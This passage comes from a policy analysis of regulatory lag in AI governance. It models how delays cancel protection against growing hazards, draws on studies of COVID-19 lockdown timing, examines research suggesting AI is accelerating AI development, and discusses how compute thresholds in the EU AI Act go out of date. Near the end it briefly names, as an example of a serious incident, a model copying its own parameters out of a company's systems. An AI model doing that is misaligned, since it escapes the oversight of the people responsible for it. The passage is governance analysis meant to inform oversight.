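The choice of period has a larger effect when the hazard grows. At T = 12, starting from 0.1%, a 17-month lag cancels 7% of the protection over five years and 56% over two. Someone could therefore make the same delay look harmless by choosing a long period or disastrous by choosing a short one. At T = 3.6, the period hardly matters beyond about three and a half years, because by then a catastrophe has almost certainly happened.

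#### Recoverable harms add up

The count stops after one catastrophe, but fraud, accidents and ordinary cyberattacks can happen repeatedly. The total harm from these repeated events is proportional to the cumulative hazard itself, so the share of protection that the lag cancels becomes H(L)/H(D).

If the rate of harm is constant over 60 months, a 17-month lag cancels 28% of the protection and a 48-month lag cancels 80%, which are the lags' shares of the period. If the rate doubles every 7 months, the lags cancel 1% and 30%. These figures are close to those in the second table because, when a catastrophe is unlikely, it makes little difference that it can happen only once.

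The contrast is much larger when a catastrophe is almost certain. If recoverable harm, such as losses from scams, doubles every 3.6 months, a 48-month lag cancels only about 10% of the protective value, because 90% of the harm over five years would come in the final year and the response prevents all of that. If the hazard is catastrophic and grows at the same speed from 0.1% a month, the same lag cancels practically all of the protective value, because the catastrophe would almost certainly happen before the response began and couldn't be undone.

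### What earlier COVID-19 lockdowns would have changed

The early COVID-19 pandemic is the best-studied recent case of a delayed response to exponential growth. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that lockdowns work far better before a disease has spread beyond containment, even though officials know less then, and that early action on AI may have the same advantage.

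Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues estimated in *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) that European cases initially doubled about every three days, and that control measures took about nine days to affect the case numbers. Nine days are three doublings, so cases grew about eightfold between a government's decision and the first sign that it had worked. They also calculated that doubling the number of hospital beds would give hospitals only three more days before they filled. Similarly, if a hazard keeps doubling at a steady rate, a response that halves it sets it back by only one doubling time.

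Several groups have estimated what would have happened if governments had acted at a different time. The simplest model is from Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues' *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022). They fitted three daily growth rates to England's confirmed cases, for the periods before any measures, under voluntary distancing and under lockdown. They then reran the model with both sets of measures starting earlier.

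*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) used a much more detailed model of England, with separate regions, age groups, hospitals and care homes. For Italy, *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19* compared the actual trend in cases with one in which lockdown began a week earlier. Arnold and colleagues also report an estimate by Pei and colleagues for the United States.

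| Study | Change in timing | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues, England | One week earlier | 74% fewer confirmed cases |
| Arnold and colleagues, England | Two weeks earlier | 93% fewer confirmed cases |
| Knock and colleagues, England | One week earlier | 47% fewer deaths |
| Knock and colleagues, England | One week later | 173% more deaths |
| *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19*, Italy | One week earlier | 60% fewer cases, 44% fewer deaths |
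| Pei and colleagues, United States | One week earlier | 57% fewer infections, 54% fewer deaths |

Arnold and colleagues' figures follow almost entirely from the growth rate. They estimated that cases initially grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day, doubling every 3.6 days. In seven days, cases multiply by 3.8. Removing those seven days leaves 1/3.8, or 26%, of the cases, a reduction of 74%. The same calculation for fourteen days gives a reduction of 93%. The percentages therefore come mainly from 2^(L/T), where L is the lag and T is the doubling time, and would hold for anything that grew at that speed and then responded to the measures in the same way.

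The hazard model gives a similar result while the danger is small. With a doubling time of T = 3.6 months, shortening the lag by one doubling time, from 17 months to 13.4, halves the chance of catastrophe before the response, from about 12% to 6%.

Knock and colleagues' estimate of 47% is much lower than Arnold and colleagues' 74%, though the two models count different things. The gap is probably partly because Knock and colleagues moved only the lockdown, while Arnold and colleagues also moved the voluntary measures that came before it. The 47% estimate also has a wide range. Knock and colleagues estimate that 48,600 people died in the first wave, and that between 15,900 and 38,400 would have died if lockdown had started a week earlier.

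Starting the lockdown earlier would also have prevented more deaths than extending it. Knock and colleagues estimated that starting a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in the first wave, while ending two weeks later would have prevented about 8,300 by early December.

All these studies compare real events with simulated ones, since no country could try both dates. Their findings also have exceptions. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, found that earlier lockdowns would have reduced hospital admissions in most cases. For the second lockdown, the effect of an extra week was inconclusive, and people had already been reducing their contacts before it began. Similarly, a delay in introducing an AI rule would do less harm if companies had already reduced the danger themselves.

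The comparison with AI is imperfect in other ways too. Infections cause further infections, so a late lockdown faces a larger epidemic that takes weeks to shrink, whereas the hazard model assumes that the response ends the danger at once, however large it has become. The epidemic is probably the better comparison for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. COVID-19 deaths also add up like recoverable harms, so a late lockdown could still save many lives, which is less true of a late response to a catastrophe.

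#### Steering needs a much shorter delay than stopping

In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, the control engineer Casella (2020) asked whether governments could manage the epidemic by tightening and loosening measures in response to daily figures. He found that this is feasible only if the total delay, from infection to a new measure, is less than about a quarter of the doubling time. Before lockdown, cases were doubling every four to six days, and the actual delay was nine to 12 days. Governments were therefore about ten times too slow to manage the epidemic this way.

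Governments could still stop the epidemic with a strong enough lockdown, but they had to allow for growth that was already on the way. In Casella's model, active cases peaked at eight times their level at lockdown in Italy and ten times in France, so a government that waited until hospitals were half full would have been much too late.

If the same limit applied to AI, a regulator that adjusted its rules to each new measurement of capability would need to react within about seven weeks at a doubling time of 7 months, and in less than four weeks at a doubling time of 3.6 months. No ordinary legislative process is nearly that fast. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Casella derived his limit for epidemics and for a particular class of control methods. Still, a legislature with a long lag would probably do better to pass a strong measure in advance, set to take effect at a given level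 of capability, than to plan on fine-tuning its response as AI improves.

### Models of a late pause in AI development

Among published models, Gan's are the closest to these calculations. In his scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts in every field. The hazard of catastrophe rises from about 0.5% a month to a rate at which one would normally happen within a month. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months.

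AI progress accelerates in Gan's scenario, so the hazard does not double at a steady pace. The formula for the cancelled share still works because it depends only on the cumulative hazard at each date. It implies that a fully effective response would lose about 19% of its protective value if it arrived 12 months after the scenario starts, and about 69% if it arrived after 17 months.

Gan studies a more realistic response, a temporary pause during which safety research continues. The simple model leaves out a risk of pausing, which is that companies keep running their existing models, and these can still cause a catastrophe. Early on this risk is small, since the models are not very dangerous and almost all of the hazard is still ahead. A 12-month pause at the very start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if companies move their development computing power into safety research.

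As the pause starts later, its harm grows and its benefit shrinks. If safety research continues only at its usual level, a pause that starts after month 15.9 raises the chance of catastrophe. Its cancelled share is then more than 100%, which cannot happen in the simple model. This result assumes that companies resume exactly the same path after the pause and that the danger ends when the 18 months of development are complete. If advanced models stayed dangerous afterwards, what researchers learned during a late pause would remain useful, and the pause might still be worthwhile.

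The AI Futures Project argues instead that slowing down matters most late in the process, when haste is riskier and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. Gan tested a version of this argument. When he assumed that safety research would become three times as productive by the end, an immediate 12-month pause was still best. When he also assumed that half of what researchers learned early on would become useless for later models, the best time to start the pause moved to month 9.2. Pausing then lowered the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing immediately.

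On those numbers, a government loses far more by missing the window than it gains by timing its action perfectly, so one with an uncertain lag should aim to be early. Epidemiologists face the same choice with measures that people will tolerate only for a limited time. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that it is sometimes better to delay such a measure while learning more about the disease. But when an epidemic grows as quickly as COVID-19 did at first, there is effectively no time to learn before deciding.

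## What changes if AI progress itself speeds up?

The calculations so far assumed that each doubling takes as long as the one before. Legislators may have less time than those calculations suggest, because AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If they contribute more as they improve, each doubling could take less time than the last.

### Slow and fast takeoff

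Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI a takeoff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Bostrom also considered what governments could do at each speed of takeoff. During a slow takeoff they could train experts, try one policy after another and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff would leave too little time to build new regulatory systems, though governments could apply the ones they already had. In a fast takeoff, the outcome would depend almost entirely on earlier preparations.

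In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so in a slow takeoff people would notice a very unusual boom before the most extreme growth began.

Christiano's slow takeoff can still be fast for a legislature. Output doubles over four years, which is about how long the US rules in GAO's 2009 sample took on average. An agency that started work on a rule at the beginning of the boom might publish it just as output finished doubling. Bostrom would probably call the same takeoff moderate.

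The economic definition also gives poor warning. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and that part grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output grows by 12% in the first year, by 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third, even though AI's growth rate stays the same. A government that waited for unusual economic figures would have about a year from the first one before growth became enormous.

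### How AI research could speed itself up

In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good described how machines that can design better machines could hand the next round of design to the improved machines, so that progress may reinforce itself. Bostrom expressed the speed of this process as the effort going into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. The speed rises only if effort grows faster than difficulty.

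Each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last only if research speeds up by more than the required work grows. Suppose each doubling makes research 50% faster, while the next one requires 35% more work. The next doubling then takes 1.35/1.5, or 90%, as long as the last. If it requires 65% more work instead, it takes 110% as long, so progress slows even though AI is speeding up research.

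Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* models the acceleration of AI progress as gradual automation, in which AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, rather than as a sudden change when a machine becomes able to improve itself. He distinguishes growth in what AI can do from growth in its effects on the world, which may come later. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive work arrives by 2100, he estimated a 25% chance that the step from AI that can automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them would take less than a year, and a 50% chance that it would take less than three years. The EU's AI Act took more than three years just to get from proposal to publication.

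He estimated a slower transition for AI research alone, with only a 30% chance of going from 20% to full automation in under three years. He expected this automation to begin earlier than in the wider economy.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Over eleven weeks from August to October, METR's staff studied the company's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

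METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that date (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and would mean much less acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the higher figure could be right.

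METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had mattered in late 2025. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. They also report that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

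Readers cannot check much of this and have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR states at the start of its assessment that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions.

#### A single jump or continuing acceleration?

The published scores could also show a one-time jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong forum user replotted METR's graph and found that the data fitted well with a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On this reading, there is still real acceleration, but less of it.

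Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a one-time jump with Mythos and no other change in pace. Unreleased internal models make that explanation less plausible, and including recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Neither reading shows that doubling times will keep shrinking. METR compared two rates, one before October 2025 and one after. If the pace of progress doubled once and then held steady, the steady-growth calculations would still apply, just with a shorter doubling time. Epoch AI tests for both possibilities, fitting straight lines with a single bend as well as curves that steepen continuously. One year of faster progress is very little data to distinguish between them.

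#### Finding out late

The assessment also shows how long the noticing stage can be. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

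METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that delay allowed about one doubling before outsiders learned that the threshold might have been crossed, and no government had yet started to draft anything.

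### From twice the progress to ten times the research speed

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps.

Better models come from more training compute and better methods for using it. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose methods used to provide half of the progress. For the pace of progress to double, their contribution must triple. If they used to provide two thirds, it must rise by a factor of 2.5. Because the size of the acceleration is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

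Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If research labour and computing power matter equally, the speed at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power, researchers would have to work four times as fast to double that speed and nine times as fast to triple it.

Third, faster progress uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so keeping up the higher pace requires more and more help from AI. Cotra concludes that researchers may now be about ten times as fast, though she calls this very uncertain. She means that each researcher does ten days' worth of everything in one day, including thinking, reading and typing. Ten extra colleagues would help much less, because people working in parallel have to coordinate and wait for one another.

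If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

The arithmetic in the first two steps seems sound, but the result depends heavily on METR's figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give a speed-up of about 2.6 to 3.2 instead of four to nine. That would be large but would not suggest that superintelligence is months away.

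A calculation from the summer by Kwa (2026), also at METR, supports a lower number. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, each researcher's output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. He lowered this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code than people do for the same purpose and may produce a lot of low-value code.

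Kwa's estimate is for earlier models and leaves out any help with tasks other than coding, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's. It does show that a tenfold speed-up would require either big changes within a few months or much more help from AI with those other tasks.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff say internal models make them about 12 times as fast, but self-reports are weak evidence. In an earlier METR trial that Kwa cites, developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about that much. Many of those developers had little experience with AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff. Still, when Anthropic reported a fourfold speed-up in the spring, Redwood Research considered even that very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

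### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Let the first doubling take T₁ months, and let each later one take a fraction r of the time before it. The time needed for n doublings is then

T₁ × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months (T₁ = 3.6) and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before (r = 0.9), a 17-month lag contains about six doublings, compared with 4.7 if every doubling takes 3.6 months. With r = 0.8, it contains about 13. These values of r are only examples, because nobody has measured how quickly doubling times shrink, or whether they do.

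As n grows, the total time approaches a limit of T₁/(1 − r), which is 36 months for r = 0.9 and 18 months for r = 0.8. The formula produces infinitely many doublings within that time, so it can't give a number of doublings for a 48-month lag.

Neither date should be read as a forecast of superintelligence. The limit exists because the formula lets doubling times shrink forever, and infinitely many shrinking intervals can add up to a finite length. At r = 0.8, the 21st doubling would take about 30 hours and the 31st about three. No developer could train and test a new model in that time. Even the 13 doublings within 17 months would turn a time horizon of 20 hours into one of about 80 working years, which no test could measure.

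Real doubling times must stop shrinking at some point, but the acceleration can still be harmful. Suppose they shrink as before, at r = 0.8, until they reach one month, and then stay there. A finite period no longer contains infinitely many doublings, but a 17-month lag still contains almost ten, about twice as many as under steady growth.

### Acceleration hurts slow responses most

Suppose, as in the steady case, that the hazard starts at 0.1% a month and doubles whenever capability doubles. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe before a response that takes eight months and before one that takes 17 months. The EU's 2026 amendment took eight months from proposal to publication.

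| Length of each doubling | Doublings in 17 months | Catastrophe before month 8 | Catastrophe before month 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3.6 months | 4.7 | 1.9% | 12% |
| 90% of the last | 6.1 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 80% of the last | 13 | 2.1% | 98% |
| 80% of the last, but at least one month | 9.7 | 2.1% | 72% |

In all four rows, a catastrophe within five years is almost certain without a response, so the last column is also roughly the share of the response's protective value lost to a 17-month lag. That loss is about an eighth under steady growth and nearly total in the third row.

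Acceleration makes little difference to a response that takes eight months, because doubling times have not shortened much by then and the four cases are still close together. Most of the extra danger comes near the end of a long lag. In the third row, the chance of catastrophe is 30% by month 15, 58% by month 16 and 98% by month 17. Someone who watched only the first eight months would struggle to tell which case they were in, and by the time the difference was obvious, a normal legislative process would be too slow.

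A warning also leaves less time to act. Suppose danger begins after ten doublings and the warning comes after five. Under steady growth, 18 months remain, just enough to pass a law that takes 17 months. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before (r = 0.9), just under nine months remain, and with r = 0.8, about four. In both faster cases the new law would arrive too late, so protection would depend on measures already in force, such as companies' safety duties or powers that an agency can use at once.

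These figures assume that today's hazard is known. If the total risk is fixed instead, acceleration mostly delays the danger, as a shorter doubling time did under steady growth. But almost all of the risk would still fall within a few months, and a response that missed those months would prevent very little of it.

### What could stop doublings from shrinking

#### Computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, which use scarce chips. If thinking comes to take almost no time or effort but experiments still need those chips, researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

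The models already account for limited computing power, which reduces the gain from faster researchers but doesn't eliminate it. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, making researchers 100 times as fast speeds up research about 13-fold, and doubling the pace of research requires researchers to be about 3.5 times as fast. In a stricter model, where each experiment needs a fixed amount of both labour and computing power, extra labour would soon achieve nothing.

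Kwa's data rule out the claim that coding and the other tasks in a researcher's own work must grow in fixed proportion. If they had to, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code, but Anthropic reported an eightfold increase. This is useful evidence about coding, but it doesn't settle whether labour can replace computing power.

METR has better evidence on that question, though most of it is secret. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

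Computing power is also growing, by Kwa's estimate threefold a year, which is enough by itself to increase research input about 1.6-fold. Whether this growth can continue depends on money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

Part of that increase is an effect of averaging. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Once Anthropic makes up most of the total, this effect runs out, and total growth will speed up further only if an individual company's growth speeds up.

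#### Harder ideas

If each improvement takes more work to find than the last, doubling times can stay the same or grow longer even as AI becomes more helpful. In her third step, Cotra uses this effect to infer a bigger speed-up today, but it can also count against her conclusion because it makes each further acceleration harder.

Surveys give a hint of whether AI's help is growing quickly enough. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The multiplier therefore rises by about 54% in the first year and 25% in the second. If the estimates and forecast are right, the growth in AI's help is slowing, and the rising difficulty of AI research could come to offset it.

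But forecasts of this kind have recently been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate of 2. METR also did not find strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which suggests an early slowdown is less likely, though its best evidence is again redacted.

#### Slow tests in the real world

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects to Bostrom's fast takeoff on the grounds that scientific and engineering projects do not happen in hours or days. This is a strong objection, since a new drug still has to go through trials and a new chip factory takes years to build, however clever its designers are.

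The objection is weaker for a takeoff that lasts a year or two. Developers can improve software without building anything physical. Even when each doubling was assumed to take at least a month, which allows plenty of time for tests, the chance of catastrophe before a 17-month response was still 72%. The critique also cited 60 years of slow but steady progress in AI, which no longer describes the field.

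Research that can't be tested quickly is a more convincing limit. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks, and its staff found AI's designs for new tests of AI systems useless. If progress comes to depend on the kind of judgement needed to design such tests, people will have to do more of the work, and the doubling time may stop shrinking well before it reaches a month.

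### Can institutions speed up too?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Societies would then face a rapid series of decisions, many of them hard to reverse, about issues such as new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorships and the moral status of digital beings. They worry that human judgement and institutions would not speed up along with the research.

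If a century of progress happened in five years, technology would change roughly 20 times as fast as usual. An EU law that took 17 months would then span about 28 years of ordinary change, and a US rule that took 48 months would span about 80 years, roughly the time from 1920s radio to the web.

Governments could also use AI to draft rules, compare evidence and sort public comments in hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI may help with some of the challenges, but argue that some decisions will come before suitable AI exists. They therefore recommend preparing now instead of leaving every challenge to future systems.

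Using AI to speed up rulemaking also runs into the same kind of bottleneck as AI research. Suppose a US rule takes 48 months and preparing the proposal takes half of that, roughly as in GAO's sample. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, the rule still takes more than 26 months unless the later steps speed up too. Some of those steps are slow by design, such as the 60-day wait before a major rule can normally take effect, and others depend on politicians reaching agreement.

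There is little evidence so far that AI has shortened lawmaking, whereas METR has at least measured faster progress inside an AI company. Governments could also gain less than the calculation implies, because companies that oppose a rule can use AI to write longer comments and prepare more lawsuits, which the agency has to answer.

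## Do rules go out of date, and can they be written to last?

Lawmakers write rules for the technology they can see, so a rule can take effect in time and still be suited to an earlier kind of AI. The earlier calculations left out this second problem with regulatory lag, because they were based on the assumption that a late rule still works as designed.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, for example, sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to the European Parliament's briefing. These categories work for software with a single purpose, such as ranking job applicants, but work poorly for a large language model, which can rank applicants for one customer and write malware for another. The draft had no chapter on such models until Parliament and Council added one.

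In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the Act then fell behind a second time. The new chapter relied on the computing power used to train a model and on duties before release. But companies found that models improved when given more time to compute their answers, and began updating models repeatedly after release. The EU therefore needed a code of practice to adjust the rules again. Leicht thinks SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have become outdated in the same way, because its compute thresholds would not reliably identify today's leading models.

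Some of this was foreseeable, since OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model, the year before the Commission's draft. Different parts of one law can also go out of date at very different rates. The draft's rules on hiring software, for example, have aged well because they apply whatever technique the software uses.

### Why compute thresholds age

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training ends, and because it separates a few very expensive models from thousands of cheap ones. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give an approximation for many large language models:

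training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations.

| Where | Threshold (operations) | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | Model normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video | In use, not binding |
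| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra safety duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Developer had to report to the government | Revoked |
| South Korea's AI law | 10^26 | Part of the definition of high-performance AI | In force |

#### Computing at the time of use

None of these thresholds counts inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. The Commission's guidelines include only activities that improve a model before deployment. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, US and UK approaches addressed inference.

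In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) treats a tenfold increase in inference, as a rule of thumb, as equivalent to 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations is well below the EU threshold, but with 10,000 times as much inference (four tenfold increases), it would perform like a model trained with almost 10^27. By the same rule, it would need only about 27 times as much inference to match a model at the threshold.

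The rule of thumb has limits, because many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference and the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming. Still, Ord thought that by early 2025 OpenAI's deep research tool might already outperform a model trained with 10^26 operations, while technically falling below that threshold. Bengio and colleagues also warn that inference-time scaling may make thresholds based on training compute less effective.

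Adding inference compute to the total would not easily fix the problem. Unlike training compute, inference compute varies with the user and the task, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference, but he concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

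Governments could instead regulate models while they run. Ansari rated 20 ways of doing this and found that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use. However, none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

#### Cheaper training and too many models

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed threat to compute-based rules, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who describes fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One method is distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer doesn't have to count the compute that trained the larger model, but does have to count the compute it uses to generate private training data. A distilled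 model could therefore have much of the larger model's ability and stay below the threshold.

The threshold can also become too broad. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. Yet the Act uses this number to identify models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. It may therefore catch ordinary models trained with a lot of compute while missing a more dangerous one that relies on inference.

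The purpose of the threshold determines whether covering "too many models" is a fault. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reads the Act as referring to a moving set of models at or above the current frontier, which implies that the threshold should rise over time. But it adds that keeping the threshold below the frontier could be justified if society adapts too slowly to more capable models. This seems right for misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous when 30 other models can do the same. Regulators may save time by raising the threshold, but they should not raise it merely because more companies have reached it.

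### A simple model of ageing

Suppose a rule's effect shrinks by a constant proportion with each doubling of AI capability. Let g be the number of times the effect halves for each doubling. If the rule takes L months to apply after lawmakers settle its content, and capability doubles every T months, the share of its designed effect left on arrival is

2^(−gL/T)

With g = 0.1, the effect halves once every ten doublings. At a doubling time of 7 months, a 17-month lag contains about 2.4 doublings, or 0.24 of a halving, so about 85% of the effect remains. The table shows the share that remains for other lags, doubling times and values of g.

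| Value of g | 17 months, T = 7 | 17 months, T = 3.6 | 48 months, T = 7 | 48 months, T = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92% | 85% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 72% | 62% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 37% | 24% | 6% |

A rule keeps losing effect after it comes into force. Its effect halves every T/g months. At g = 0.1, that is 70 months if T is 7 and 36 months if T is 3.6. With the 36-month halving time, a law that arrived after 17 months with 72% of its effect would have about 23% left after five years in force.

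Even modest ageing can undo much of a rule's benefit if the danger is growing. For example, if a rule is designed to remove all of a hazard that doubles every 3.6 months, but is only 72% effective by the time it takes effect, 28% of the hazard remains. That remainder would grow back to the original level in under seven months, even if the rule aged no further.

These percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured g, which probably varies a lot between rules. A duty to report serious accidents may hardly age, while a rule that names a particular training technique could become useless within a year.

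Rules may also age unevenly. If companies spend three years training larger and larger models in the same way, capability may double many times while a compute threshold keeps working reasonably well. The threshold could then lose most of its usefulness within a few months once inference becomes the main source of progress. The formula is therefore better for understanding how ageing and speed combine than for predicting when a particular law will fail.

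### Ways to keep a rule current

#### Broad principles

Lawmakers can state a general duty and leave companies to work out how to meet it. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents, without listing every possible danger. Under the Commission's guidelines, a "serious incident" includes a model copying its own parameters out of a company's systems, so regulators could cover an unusual new danger without asking Parliament for another law.

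The weakness of rules based on principles is that companies get a lot of say over what the words mean. Karanai Margan's article for actuaries, *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, notes that such rules depend heavily on trust and on companies being open. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, is enforcing definitions that partly follow the companies' own criteria. A developer decides which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but does not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let regulators compare companies without making every company test the same way.

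#### Delegated powers

A legislature can let another body update the details of a law, so that changes don't require a new one. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

If the Commission updated the rules every 12 months, and each update took four months from design to application, the rules in force would always have been designed between four and 16 months earlier. With g = 0.1 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would keep between 73% and 93% of their designed effect. Without updates, they would fall to 40% by month 48 and keep falling. This assumes that each update fully restores the rule. If training compute has become the wrong thing to measure, changing the number will not be enough, so the power to add other indicators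 may be more useful.

The Commission has been slow to use either power. In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that it planned to brief governments that September on updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to one, and the official text of July 2026 still has 10^25. A power to act quickly achieves little if the law sets no deadline for acting "when necessary" and officials would rather wait.

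#### Codes of practice

A code of practice turns a broad duty into specific steps. Experts and companies can revise it more easily than legislators can revise a statute. The EU's code for general-purpose models, published in 2025, takes the place of missing technical standards. Developers can follow the code or show that they meet their duties in another adequate way.

This flexibility makes the code easier to keep current, but leaves much to settle later. For example, Commitment 8 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment by examining the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding law and its purpose, and then offers a checklist. The report is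 useful, but it came more than a year after the code.

#### Capability-based tests

Regulating a model for what it can do seems more sensible than regulating it for how much computing went into it. A rule covering models that could give a beginner serious help with making a biological weapon would apply whether the ability came from training, inference or distillation. The AI Act already allows this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model should not count.

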